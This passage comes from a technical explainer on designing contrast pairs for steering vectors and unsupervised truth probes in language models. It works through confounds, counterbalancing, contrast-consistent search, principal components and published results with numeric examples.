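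The choice of reading position mattered far more. Without averaging over the reply's tokens, the paper's own method scored 4.26 in the complex direction and 4.73 in the simple one, so steering no longer separated the two. Averaging also improved contrastive activation addition, from 5.37 to 8.00 in the complex direction and from 4.18 to 2.85 in the simple one. This fits with style being spread over many words.

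Other concepts have no natural opposite, so the choice of negative text determines what remains in the vector. For example, one concept in the AxBench benchmark is references to objects in JSON, a data storage format. Subtracting activations on random texts from those on texts about JSON would leave code and data in the vector along with JSON. AxBench also has hard negatives, such as code that manipulates data structures but never mentions JSON. Subtracting activations on these instead would remove more of what JSON shares with other code.

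### Counterbalancing

If a confound (a property that changes together with the concept) can't stay the same within a pair, the writer can reverse its sign in half of the pairs. Suppose a property adds *c* to the difference when the positive member has it and −*c* when the negative member has it. If the positive member has it in a share *p* of the pairs, the mean difference vector contains

(2*p* − 1) *c*

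With *p* = 1 the whole confound remains, with *p* = 0.6 a fifth of it remains, and with *p* = 0.5 it cancels. Flipping a coin for each pair gives *p* = 0.5 only on average. The resulting imbalance typically leaves about 6% of the confound in a set of 290 pairs and about 20% in a set of 25. If the label word has a much larger effect than the concept, 20% is a serious error, so a small set needs an exact half-and-half split.

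**Swapping the answer letters** removes the difference between "A" and "B", and between an option listed first and one listed second. Models have a direction for answer position alone. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) groups activations in the stem of a multiple-choice question by the answer position the model predicts, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Adding the resulting vector to the activations shifts them towards the target position. A behaviour vector built from questions where the target answer is always under "A" would also contain such a direction.

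The answers can be "True" and "False" or "Correct" and "Incorrect" as well as "Yes" and "No". Averaging over several word pairs reduces the part of the difference that is specific to each word, but it doesn't remove the agreement that "Yes", "True" and "Correct" all express. Agreement cancels only if half of the questions have a negative answer, so that the true member of those pairs ends in a word such as "No".

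**Crossing letters with label words.** If "Yes" is always option (A), a set can have equal numbers of "A" and "B" and of "Yes" and "No" but contain only two of the four letter-word combinations. The separate effects of letter and word then cancel, but a joint effect can remain. Using all four combinations equally often cancels the joint effect too.

A sentence frame is the grammatical pattern around the content, such as "The doctor said she would call back". Varying the frames averages out each frame's effect on the concept, and varying the nouns inside them does the same for the nouns' effects. Braun notes that gender and profession are entangled in word embeddings, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". If every pair is about a doctor, the vector for gender may contain a shift from doctor to nurse. Varying the profession averages out such shifts unless they all go the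 same way, for instance towards caring jobs.

A difference in length can survive averaging, because many models add a vector for each position to the token's own vector at the input. If the false text is always one token longer, each subtraction compares neighbouring positions and the average keeps the difference between them. The writer can match lengths within each pair, or make the true text longer in half of the pairs and the false text longer in the other half. Length has to be counted in tokens, because a single word may be several tokens.

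The two texts in a pair should be read at the same kind of token. If one ends in a full stop and the other in a word, reading the last token compares punctuation with a word. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* builds vectors in four ways, all using the activation at the last prompt token. This is safe when every prompt ends the same way. Otherwise the writer has to mark which token to read in each text.

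These rules cancel a confound only to the extent that it adds the same amount in every pair. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found a case where balancing was not enough. They randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour and, for "Yes" or "No" options, which word did, so that all combinations appeared equally often. They steered two chat models on 40 datasets and measured steerability, which is how fast the model's preference for the target answer rises as they add more of the vector.

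The answer's letter ("A" or "B") and word ("Yes" or "No") still affected the result. The model was easier to steer on one corrigibility dataset when the target answer was "B", and on one self-awareness dataset when it was "A". Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than steering towards "No". These two factors explained a large part of the variation between questions on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others. Tan and colleagues conclude that balancing the data doesn't fix this bias.

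An interaction between the behaviour and the answer label would explain the imbalance. If the model represents the behaviour as *v*_A when the answer is "A" and as *v*_B when it is "B", a balanced set gives their average, (*v*_A + *v*_B)/2. Averaging cancels the label word, but the result may fit one kind of question better than the other. Tan and colleagues measured the model's outputs, though, so the imbalance could also arise in the layers after the one where they added the vector.

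### Twenty-five pairs written by an agent

Researchers now often have language models write the pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automates the construction of contrasting prompts for vectors that move a model from one word to another. Such a vector should act only on the intended meaning of the source word, so the choice of negative prompts matters. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) give an agent tools for analysing activations, along with written instructions for each task. The instructions for detecting a named concept include several of the rules above.

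Balasubramanian and Feizi ask an agent for 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the token that carries the concept. For gender, one pair is "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". The agent marks the pronoun in both sentences so that the tool reads the activation at the same place. It must vary the grammatical role of the marked word (subject, object, possessive), mix statements with questions, and use different professions and domains, so that the direction is not "anchored to one syntactic frame". It must also keep the sentences short and natural, avoid stereotypes, and state which side of the concept counts as positive.

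Changing the grammatical role also changes the label words, from "she" and "he" to "her" and "him" or "her" and "his". But these are all pronouns, so the average still contains whatever is specific to gender in pronouns. Pairs such as "mother" and "father" would reduce that pronoun-specific part. With only 25 pairs, it is best to use a new frame for each one.

The instructions also list formality as a possible concept, and the rule of changing one token limits how much of it a pair can capture. A writer can replace "purchase" with "buy" or "children" with "kids", but formality also shows in sentence structure and in how directly a writer makes a request. Pairs that differ in one word would therefore give a vector for formal vocabulary, while allowing more differences would capture more of the style along with more of the content.

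### Correcting a faulty set

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) trains probes for bias on 70 biased and 70 neutral statements, covering gender, race, age, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. It gives "Women are too emotional to be CEOs" as an example of a biased statement and "The engineer solved the problem efficiently" as a neutral one. Suppose we subtracted the neutral statement's last-token activation from the biased statement's.

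The two statements differ in much more than bias. The biased one is an insulting, present-tense generalization about a social group, while the neutral one is a complimentary report of a past event involving an individual. They also differ in subject and length.

The first correction is to give both members of a pair the same content. We can write a multiple-choice question whose options are the biased statement and an alternative about the same group, so that the members differ only in the answer letter. This slightly changes the concept, from a text that contains a stereotype to an answer that chooses one. The letter also becomes a confound, so the stereotype has to be option (A) in half of the questions and option (B) in the other half.

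Tone is still a problem, because choosing the stereotype always means choosing the insult. Some stereotypes are flattering, so we can cancel tone the same way we cancel the letter. In the table's four questions, the letter is balanced within each tone and within each group of people, and the two options in each row have the same number of words.

| Option with the stereotype | Alternative | Letter of the stereotype | Tone of the stereotype |
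|---|---|---|---|
| Women are too emotional to be CEOs | Women can be good or bad CEOs | A | Insulting |
| Older workers are too slow to learn new software | Older workers can be quick or slow with software | B | Insulting |
| Women are by nature very good carers | Women can be good or bad carers | B | Flattering |
| Older people are always patient and wise | Older people can be patient or impatient | A | Flattering |

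Suppose that along some axis the stereotype contributes 4 to the difference, the letter contributes 3 when the stereotype is under "A" and −3 when it is under "B", and the tone contributes 2 when it is insulting and −2 when it is flattering. The four differences are 9, 3, −1 and 5, and their mean is 4, which is the stereotype's contribution. If all four questions were like the one in the top row, the mean would be 9, and 5 of that would come from the letter and the tone. The individual differences still vary widely, and if the letter had a larger effect in some questions than in others, part of that effect would remain in the mean.

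Every alternative still contains "can be" and "or", so the average would keep that phrasing. A larger set could express the same idea in other ways, such as "some are and some are not" or "it depends on the person", and could vary the question above the options. Even then, only the alternatives would allow for exceptions. Rewriting can't remove that difference, because generalising without exceptions is most of what makes a statement a stereotype.

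## Ordering and combining the differences, with and without labels

When a researcher averages difference vectors over many pairs, the order of subtraction within each pair determines whether the concept or the label word cancels. For a single pair, reversing the order only reverses the sign of the difference vector.

### One set of pairs, two averages

Let *y* be +1 for a question whose correct answer is "Yes" and −1 for a question whose correct answer is "No". Leaving out interactions and noise, always subtracting the "No" text from the "Yes" text gives

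*d* = *y* *v* + λ

The label words always come in the same order, so λ keeps its sign, while the concept vector changes sign with the correct answer. Always subtracting the false text from the true one gives

*d* = *v* + *y* λ

Now the concept keeps its sign and the label word changes.

In the three-number example, the second number stands for truth and the third for the last word. For "Are cats mammals?", subtracting the "No" text's activation from the "Yes" text's gave (0, 4, 4). For "Is 22+59=237?", whose correct answer is "No", it gives (0, −4, 4). The mean of the two differences is (0, 0, 4), which leaves only the last word. If we instead subtract the false text's activation from the true text's, the same four activations give (0, 4, 4) and (0, 4, −4), and their mean is (0, 4, 0), which leaves only truth.

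As with any counterbalanced confound, the cancellation is complete only when "Yes" and "No" answers are equally common. If a share *p* of the questions has the answer "Yes", the mean of *y* is 2*p* − 1, and the two averages are as follows.

| Share of questions answered "Yes" | Mean of "Yes" minus "No" | Mean of true minus false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | λ | *v* |
| 70% | 0.4*v* + λ | *v* + 0.4λ |
| 90% | 0.8*v* + λ | *v* + 0.8λ |
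| 100% | *v* + λ | *v* + λ |

The harm done by the leftover 0.4λ depends on the length of λ. If λ is at right angles to *v* and five times as long, then 0.4λ is twice as long as *v*, and the mean has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the concept direction *v*.

A researcher who knows the answers can correct the imbalance without discarding data. The true-minus-false differences average *v* + λ over the "Yes" questions and *v* − λ over the "No" questions. The equally weighted average of these two means is *v*, and half the gap between them is λ, the effect of the label word. This correction adds some noise. If the two groups vary equally, the variance with 70 "Yes" and 30 "No" questions is 19% higher than with 100 questions split evenly. Discarding 40 of the "Yes" questions to restore the balance would make it 67% higher.

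All of this requires knowing the right answers. Without them, a researcher can order the differences only by label word, and in a balanced set the concept then cancels out of the average. The information about truth remains in how the individual differences vary around that average.

### Removing the label word without the answers

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, starts by removing that average. It computes the mean activation of the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each of their activations, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own mean. This subtracts the mean of all the differences, which is λ in a balanced set, from each difference vector. What remains is *y* *v*, so the differences form two clusters, one around *v* and one around −*v*. The line through the two clusters gives the concept's direction, even without labels showing which cluster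 belongs to which answer.

Burns and colleagues also rescale each group by a measure of its average length, a step they describe as less essential than subtracting the mean.

They repeat the procedure separately for each prompt template, because the label words don't have the same effect in every template. Suppose the two labels differ by 6 along some axis in a template with "Yes" and "No", and by 2 in a template with "Positive" and "Negative". Subtracting the overall mean of 4 would leave 2 in every difference from the first template and −2 in every difference from the second. If truth added only 1.5 in one direction or the other, the differences would be 4 apart by template but only 3 apart by truth, and a search for the clearest split would divide them by template. Subtracting a separate mean for each template removes this offset from both. It can't remove a label-word effect that changes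 from question to question within a template, because the mean contains only what the questions have in common.

The method uses no labels, but it depends on how often each answer is correct. When 70% of the answers are "Yes", the mean of the differences is 0.4*v* + λ, so subtracting it also removes part of the concept. The differences for "Yes" questions shrink to 0.6*v*, and those for "No" questions grow to −1.4*v*. "Yes" questions then lie much closer to the boundary at zero, where a little noise can push them across. At 90% the two values are 0.2*v* and −1.8*v*. If every answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes the concept entirely.

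Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that all the 2022 experiments used balanced training sets. They report that an imbalance can impair contrast-consistent search and other unsupervised methods that use contrast pairs. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so they argue that contrast-consistent search may not be fully unsupervised. The method was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and for those questions there is no direct way to check the balance.

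### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

After the normalisation, Burns and colleagues train a linear probe whose output lies between 0 and 1:

*p*(*a*) = sigmoid(θ · *a* + *b*)

Here θ is the list of the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is interpreted as the probability that the text is true. For each question, the probe gives one value, *p*₊, for the "Yes" text and another, *p*₋, for the "No" text.

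The training adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss is

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]²

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is

min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

It is small when at least one of the two texts gets a probability near zero. The table shows both penalties for a few cases.

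| *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Neither the consistency penalty nor the confidence penalty is enough alone. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text is perfectly consistent but useless (third row), and a probe that calls every text false satisfies the confidence penalty (fourth row). Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest total loss.

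To answer a question, the method averages the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct:

½ [*p*₊ + (1 − *p*₋)]

If the result is above 0.5, the question goes into one group, and otherwise into the other. The first two rows of the table have the same loss, so training can produce either a probe for truth or a probe for falsehood. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and reported the better accuracy. This uses the labels, but only to choose between the two assignments, and it means even a worthless probe can't score below 50%.

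They also describe a way to tell which group contains the true statements without using labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statement is therefore the false one, provided that the model evaluates such compound statements correctly. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised.

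Any property that one member of each pair has and the other lacks can satisfy both penalties, so the method needs pairs in which truth is the most prominent such property.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models published between 2019 and 2021, all small by current standards. They used ten datasets that covered film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and trained on 60% of them. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

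| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Asking directly, with calibration | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| First principal component of the differences | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Search for a direction with two clusters | 70.2% | 3.7 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Asking the model directly means taking the answer it gives the higher probability. Calibration shifts the threshold until both answers are equally common, so this baseline also benefits from the balanced datasets. Contrast-consistent search beat this baseline by 4 points without using the model's output, and its accuracy varied about half as much across prompts. A probe trained with labels did much better than either, so the unsupervised search missed a good deal of information in the activations.

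The 4-point gain varied by model. It was 12.7 points for T5, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the average, and 1.7 points for UnifiedQA, a relative of T5 trained to answer questions. For RoBERTa, contrast-consistent search did 2.2 points worse than calibrated answers.

In one experiment, Burns and colleagues placed questions with wrong answers before the prompt, including an answer that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Both members of a pair share this passage, so subtraction should cancel whatever it adds to both. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models were mostly robust to the passage. A version with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt's format was unusual, not because the model imitated errors.

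Burns and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly in their transfer experiments. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on every other, including datasets with different label words. On most datasets, these probes were about as accurate as one trained on the dataset itself. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points above the average without transfer. Training on all ten datasets together added only 0.3 points. They conclude that the models may represent truth in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

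The test is somewhat easier than it sounds because they normalised each dataset's activations separately, using that dataset's own means for the "Yes" and "No" texts, so only the weights θ had to transfer. If they also chose the better of the two assignments for each test set, as they did elsewhere, a direction that pointed towards truth on film reviews and towards falsehood on news topics would have counted as a success.

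### How much of the work the pairs do

The first principal component came within 1.1 points of contrast-consistent search. It uses the same normalised difference vectors but neither of the two penalties, so constructing the pairs and subtracting one activation from the other seem to account for most of the accuracy.

A rearrangement of the prediction rule helps to explain this. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, note that the average is above 0.5 exactly when *p*₊ is larger than *p*₋. Since the sigmoid function always increases, this happens exactly when

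θ · (*a*₊ − *a*₋) > 0

The constant *b* drops out, along with everything else the two activations share. The probe's answer therefore depends only on the difference vector, however confident the probe is about each text. For this reason, Fry and colleagues suggest that researchers stop reading the outputs as probabilities. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder (its first half) was much more confident than the probe for its decoder (its second half), but the encoder probe scored 52% and the decoder probe scored 98%.

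Shared context still affects the training. If a topic pushes both members of a pair far towards the same end of the sigmoid, both outputs are near 1 or both near 0, and the consistency loss is high. The training therefore favours directions along which the midpoint between the two activations varies little from question to question. Fry and colleagues tested this account with a simpler loss that rewards a large distance between the members of a pair and penalises a large spread of the midpoints. When the penalty on the midpoints had at least 90% of the weight, the resulting direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the directions from contrast-consistent search, compared with 0.78 between repeated runs of contrast-consistent search.

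They then compared several losses on five datasets, using UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.1% accuracy, the first principal component 73.1%, and their own loss, with its balance tuned on labelled data, 75.6%. A probe trained with labels reached 86.7%. Random directions averaged 63.9%, and reached 81% on film reviews with DeBERTa, so the pairs and the normalisation can give high accuracy even without a search.

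The choice of loss still mattered in some cases. On news topics with DeBERTa, contrast-consistent search scored 50.0% and the principal component 82.5%. On Amazon reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, they scored 94.0% and 76.8%, respectively. These results cover too few datasets to predict which would score higher on a new one.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) move further away from the original training procedure. They argue that the quantity to optimise is relative contrast consistency, and they find the direction by solving an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that doesn't require repeated runs from random starts. Their versions performed about as well as the original.

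### Principal components and alternating signs

Zou and colleagues also look for the direction along which the differences vary most. For behaviours such as lying, they know which prompt in each pair calls for the behaviour, so they subtract in the same order every time. But they then reverse the sign of every second difference before running principal component analysis.

Ordinary principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting their mean. When the differences are ordered by label, their mean is *v*, so centring removes the concept and the analysis finds the main direction of the noise. But centring is useful in the normalisation of contrast-consistent search, because there the differences are in the order of the label words and their mean is λ.

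In matrix form, let *M* be the average of *d* *d*ᵀ over all differences, a table that holds the product of every two numbers in *d*, and let *m* be the mean difference vector. Without centring, the analysis uses *M*. With centring, it uses

*M* − *m* *m*ᵀ

*Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022), which studies principal component analysis in general, gives this relation. It also shows that when the leading direction of the uncentred data lies exactly along the mean, centring removes that direction and the second becomes the leading one.

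The four difference vectors (5, 3), (3, −3), (5, −3) and (3, 3) each have two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for an irrelevant property. Their mean is (4, 0), which points along the concept's axis. After centring, they are (1, 3), (−1, −3), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The variance is 1 along the concept's axis and 9 along the other, so the first principal component points along the irrelevant property's axis. If we reverse the second and fourth vectors before centring, the data are (5, 3), (−3, 3), (5, −3) and (−3, −3), with a mean of (1, 0). The variance is now 16 along the concept's axis and still 9 along the other, so the first principal component points along the concept's axis.

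Alternation makes the first principal component follow the concept only if the concept varies more than everything else. If the irrelevant property had been 5 or −5 instead of 3 or −3, its variance would have been 25, and the first principal component would have followed it with or without alternation. The plain mean would still have been (4, 0), so when the order of the pairs is known, the mean requires weaker assumptions about the data.

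Counterbalancing the label words widens the gap between the mean and the first principal component. Suppose half the true-minus-false differences are *v* + λ and half are *v* − λ. Their mean is *v*, whatever the length of λ. After alternation, the data vary along both *v* and λ, and if the two are at right angles, the first principal component lies along the longer one. Balancing the answers therefore removes λ from the mean but not from the data used to find the principal component. The researcher has to remove the label word first, as Burns and colleagues do, or read the activation at a token that is the same in both texts, as Zou and colleagues do.

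For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues don't need to alternate the order, because they pair texts at random by default, which already mixes the signs. They report that random pairs often work well enough, although pairs that differ more in the concept give more consistent results. With equal numbers of true and false texts, about half of the random pairs contain two true texts or two false ones, so truth cancels in their differences. This halves the variance due to truth but doesn't reduce the variance due to subject and wording.

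Accuracy falls well below the average in a small fraction of their runs. They attribute these failures to samples whose texts happen to differ in some superficial feature that the first principal component then picks up. This is likely when a sample contains a few dozen texts and each activation has thousands of numbers.

The sign of the principal component is still undetermined. Zou and colleagues choose it afterwards with labelled examples, so their method needs some labels before anyone can use the vector to tell honest from dishonest text.

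### A few very large differences

The plain mean gives longer difference vectors more influence, so a pair whose difference is ten times as long as the others counts as much as ten of them. Nguyen and Leng scale the differences to equal length before summing them, so every pair has the same influence on the direction. They call this method SAND (the sum of activation-based normalised differences). Zou and colleagues also scale their differences to equal length before running principal component analysis.

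Suppose nine pairs have the difference (4, 0), which is the concept, and a tenth has (0, 60) because one of its texts contains a strange symbol or a stray line of code. The plain mean is (3.6, 6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the concept. Scaling each difference to unit length first gives nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). Their mean is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the concept.

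Scaling every difference to length 1 before adding them can also make the estimate of the concept's direction worse. Suppose the model registers the concept in only one of ten pairs, where the difference has length 20, and the other nine differences have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Those nine typically add up to a noise vector of length about 3, so the unscaled sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the concept's direction. Scaling shrinks the informative difference to length 1 but leaves the noise at 3, and the cosine similarity drops to about 0.32. A long difference may mean that the texts differ in something irrelevant or that the model represents the concept strongly, and length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to read the pairs with the longest differences.

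Scaling can also undo the balancing of label words. If *v* = (4, 0) and λ = (3, 3), so that "Yes" partly resembles truth, the two kinds of difference are *v* + λ = (7, 3) and *v* − λ = (1, −3). Their plain mean is (4, 0). But the first is more than twice as long as the second, so scaling shrinks it more, and the mean of the scaled vectors is about (0.62, −0.28). Part of the label word's contribution remains even though the answers are exactly balanced. Averaging the "Yes" questions and the "No" questions separately doesn't help, because scaling has already distorted each group, so the label word's contribution has to be removed before scaling.

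These extremes did not arise in Nguyen and Leng's data, where the scaled and plain means nearly agreed. They suspect the agreement is related to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's activations to lie in a narrow cone. They also measured length after a transformation based on the model's vocabulary, but this made little difference to the direction.

Nguyen and Leng compare SAND's accuracy with that of the principal component but not with that of the plain mean. On TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice task, SAND averaged 62.3% over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, against 60.7% for the principal component. On five other question-answering benchmarks, its average advantage ranged from 0.3 to 5.0 points. For one of these benchmarks, the figure covers only the smallest model, because they could not reproduce the published figures for the two larger models. In the TruthfulQA runs, they shuffled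 the order of the two answers in each pair. This changed the principal component slightly from run to run but did not change SAND's vector, because SAND uses the labels to restore the order.

A steering test showed a larger difference. Nguyen and Leng computed directions for "male to female", "lowercase to uppercase" and "French to Spanish" from lists of word pairs, and added them to the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on texts where the most likely next word was "king". SAND's vectors raised the probability of "queen" and "King" as intended. The principal component's vectors for the first two concepts pushed the model the wrong way, as an arbitrary sign would. Its "French to Spanish" vector should have changed neither probability, but it pushed the model towards uppercase, which a wrong sign can't explain.

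Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that a few tokens dominate averages of activations, so the resulting vector reflects particular words more than the theme of the texts. To measure how much each example contributes to a concept, they first build a reference direction from gradients, which record how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its preference for one completion over another. They scale each gradient to length 1 so that no single example dominates, but this treats a vague example of the concept like a clear one. To correct for this, they then give more weight to examples that express the concept more strongly by their measure. A single setting controls how unequal the weights are, from the same weight for all examples to all the weight on one.

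## Features shared by both members of a pair that still survive

An extra word that appears in both members of a pair can survive subtraction, although it should cancel. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added such words on purpose. Methods that use no truth labels then often sorted the questions by the extra word instead of by the answer. These methods' predictions depend only on the difference vector, so it must still contain information about the word.

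### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions) and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used three datasets from Burns and colleagues' 2022 experiments: IMDb film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and short texts to classify by topic (DBpedia). After the usual normalisation, they applied contrast-consistent search, the first principal component, and k-means, which divides the difference vectors into two groups by distance. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss.

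Farquhar and colleagues used pairs of prompts about film reviews, in which one member ended by calling the sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". They then appended "Banana" to both members for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both for the rest. With Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment, which is chance. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. Contrast-consistent search did so perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in their starting weights.

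The effect varied with the model and the dataset. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations separated the right and wrong choices more strongly than they separated the two words, and the principal component and k-means still did well on the real task. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the effect throughout, although some runs of contrast-consistent search still detected the planted word.

Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the next experiment added a character's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave the review, and then stated Alice's opinion of it, randomly chosen as positive or negative. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one such sentence made the methods predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment in most cases. In T5-FLAN-XXL, this took several sentences repeating her opinion.

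In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. Instead, worked examples at the start of the prompt showed her choosing the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on the others. The principal component and k-means methods remained accurate.

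Farquhar and colleagues also tried prompts on TruthfulQA that a researcher might plausibly choose. They added an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths, with or without a sentence attributing the answers to a Professor Smith. Both versions improved accuracy with Chinchilla, especially for the principal component and k-means, while the other two models showed less systematic differences. The added text was the same in every prompt, so it can only have helped by changing the difference between activations on true and false answers. Without labels, a researcher couldn't tell which prompt to prefer.

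These experiments used one template per setting. In a separate comparison, Farquhar and colleagues found that using several templates was not systematically better than using one. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the models, and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla and on DBpedia for T5-11B.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the loss of contrast-consistent search doesn't favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, there is a probe that sorts the questions by that property and has a loss of exactly zero. The probe outputs the property's value, written as 1 or 0, for the "Yes" text and 1 minus that value for the "No" text. Its two outputs always add up to 1, which satisfies the consistency penalty, and one of them is always 0, which satisfies the confidence penalty.

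The other theorem starts from any probe, even an imperfect one, and any target classification of the questions. Wherever the probe disagrees with the target, both of its outputs *p* are replaced by 1 − *p*. For example, if the probe gives 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.3 to the "No" text, but the target answer is "No", the new outputs are 0.2 and 0.7. This flips the classification and leaves the consistency loss at 0.01.

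The proof requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so it falls from 0.09 to 0.04 when the outputs change. Farquhar and colleagues use the square of the smallest of *p*₊, *p*₋, 1 − *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋, which is 0.04 both before and after.

Both theorems prove that such probes exist as functions from texts to numbers. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems don't prove that training finds these functions, or that a linear probe can compute them from the activations. This matters for "Banana". If the word only added the same vector to both activations, a linear probe reading that vector would give both texts the same output, and the consistency loss would be high. Subtraction would remove the vector before the principal component was computed. The theorems therefore don't explain the experimental results.

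### How a shared feature changes the label word

The explanation is an interaction between the shared feature and the label word. As before, let *y* be +1 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". Let *h* be +1 when Alice favours "Yes" and −1 when she favours "No" (or +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed"). Whatever *h* adds to both activations cancels. But if the gap between "Yes" and "No" is λ + κ when *h* is +1 and λ − κ when *h* is −1, then subtracting the "No" text from the "Yes" text gives

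*d* = *y* *v* + λ + *h* κ

The vector κ is half the gap between the label word's effects in the two contexts. If "Yes" and "No" answers are equally common and so are Alice's two opinions, the mean of *d* is λ, and normalisation leaves

*y* *v* + *h* κ

The terms *v* and κ have the same form. In a contrast pair, a text is true if its label word matches the correct answer, and *v* is the effect of that match. In the Alice experiment, κ is the effect of the label word matching Alice's opinion. Both members of each pair contain the same sentence about Alice, but only one agrees with her.

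The table continues the earlier example, with truth on the first axis, the last word on the second and agreement with Alice on the third. Here *v* and λ each have length 4, and κ has length 6.

| Correct answer | Alice's opinion | "Yes" minus "No" | After normalisation | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (4, 4, 6) | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 4, 6) |
| Yes | No | (4, 4, −6) | (4, 0, −6) | (4, 4, −6) |
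| No | Yes | (−4, 4, 6) | (−4, 0, 6) | (4, −4, −6) |
| No | No | (−4, 4, −6) | (−4, 0, −6) | (4, −4, 6) |

After normalisation, the variance is 16 along the truth axis and 36 along Alice's axis, so the first principal component sorts the questions by Alice's opinion. If *v* and κ are orthogonal, as they are here, this happens whenever κ is longer than *v*.

The shared word can produce the largest signal in the normalised data without having a large effect. Suppose the two labels differ by 20 along some axis in texts that end in "Banana" and by 14, only 30% less, in texts that end in "Shed". Then λ is 17 and κ is 3. Normalisation removes the 17, and if *v* has a length of only 2, the remaining 3 is the largest signal.

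Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, derive the same kind of term. They also explain why contrast-consistent search tends to prefer the longer vector, although its loss never mentions variance. Let *X* and *Y* be the normalised activations of the two members along some direction. The variance of their difference is

E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2 E(*X* *Y*)

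where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, as the confidence penalty requires. The last term adds to the variance when the two members have opposite signs, as the consistency penalty requires. But both *v* and κ can satisfy the penalties, so the starting weights can decide between them, which would fit the mixed results for contrast-consistent search.

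Which vector is longer also depends on the layer. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The performance of probes trained without labels changed suddenly between layers, and the change came earlier in the larger models. Probes trained with labels showed no such break. The paper attributes this to the unlabelled probes' assumption that the wanted feature is the most prominent one in the differences, whereas a probe trained with labels only requires the feature to be present.

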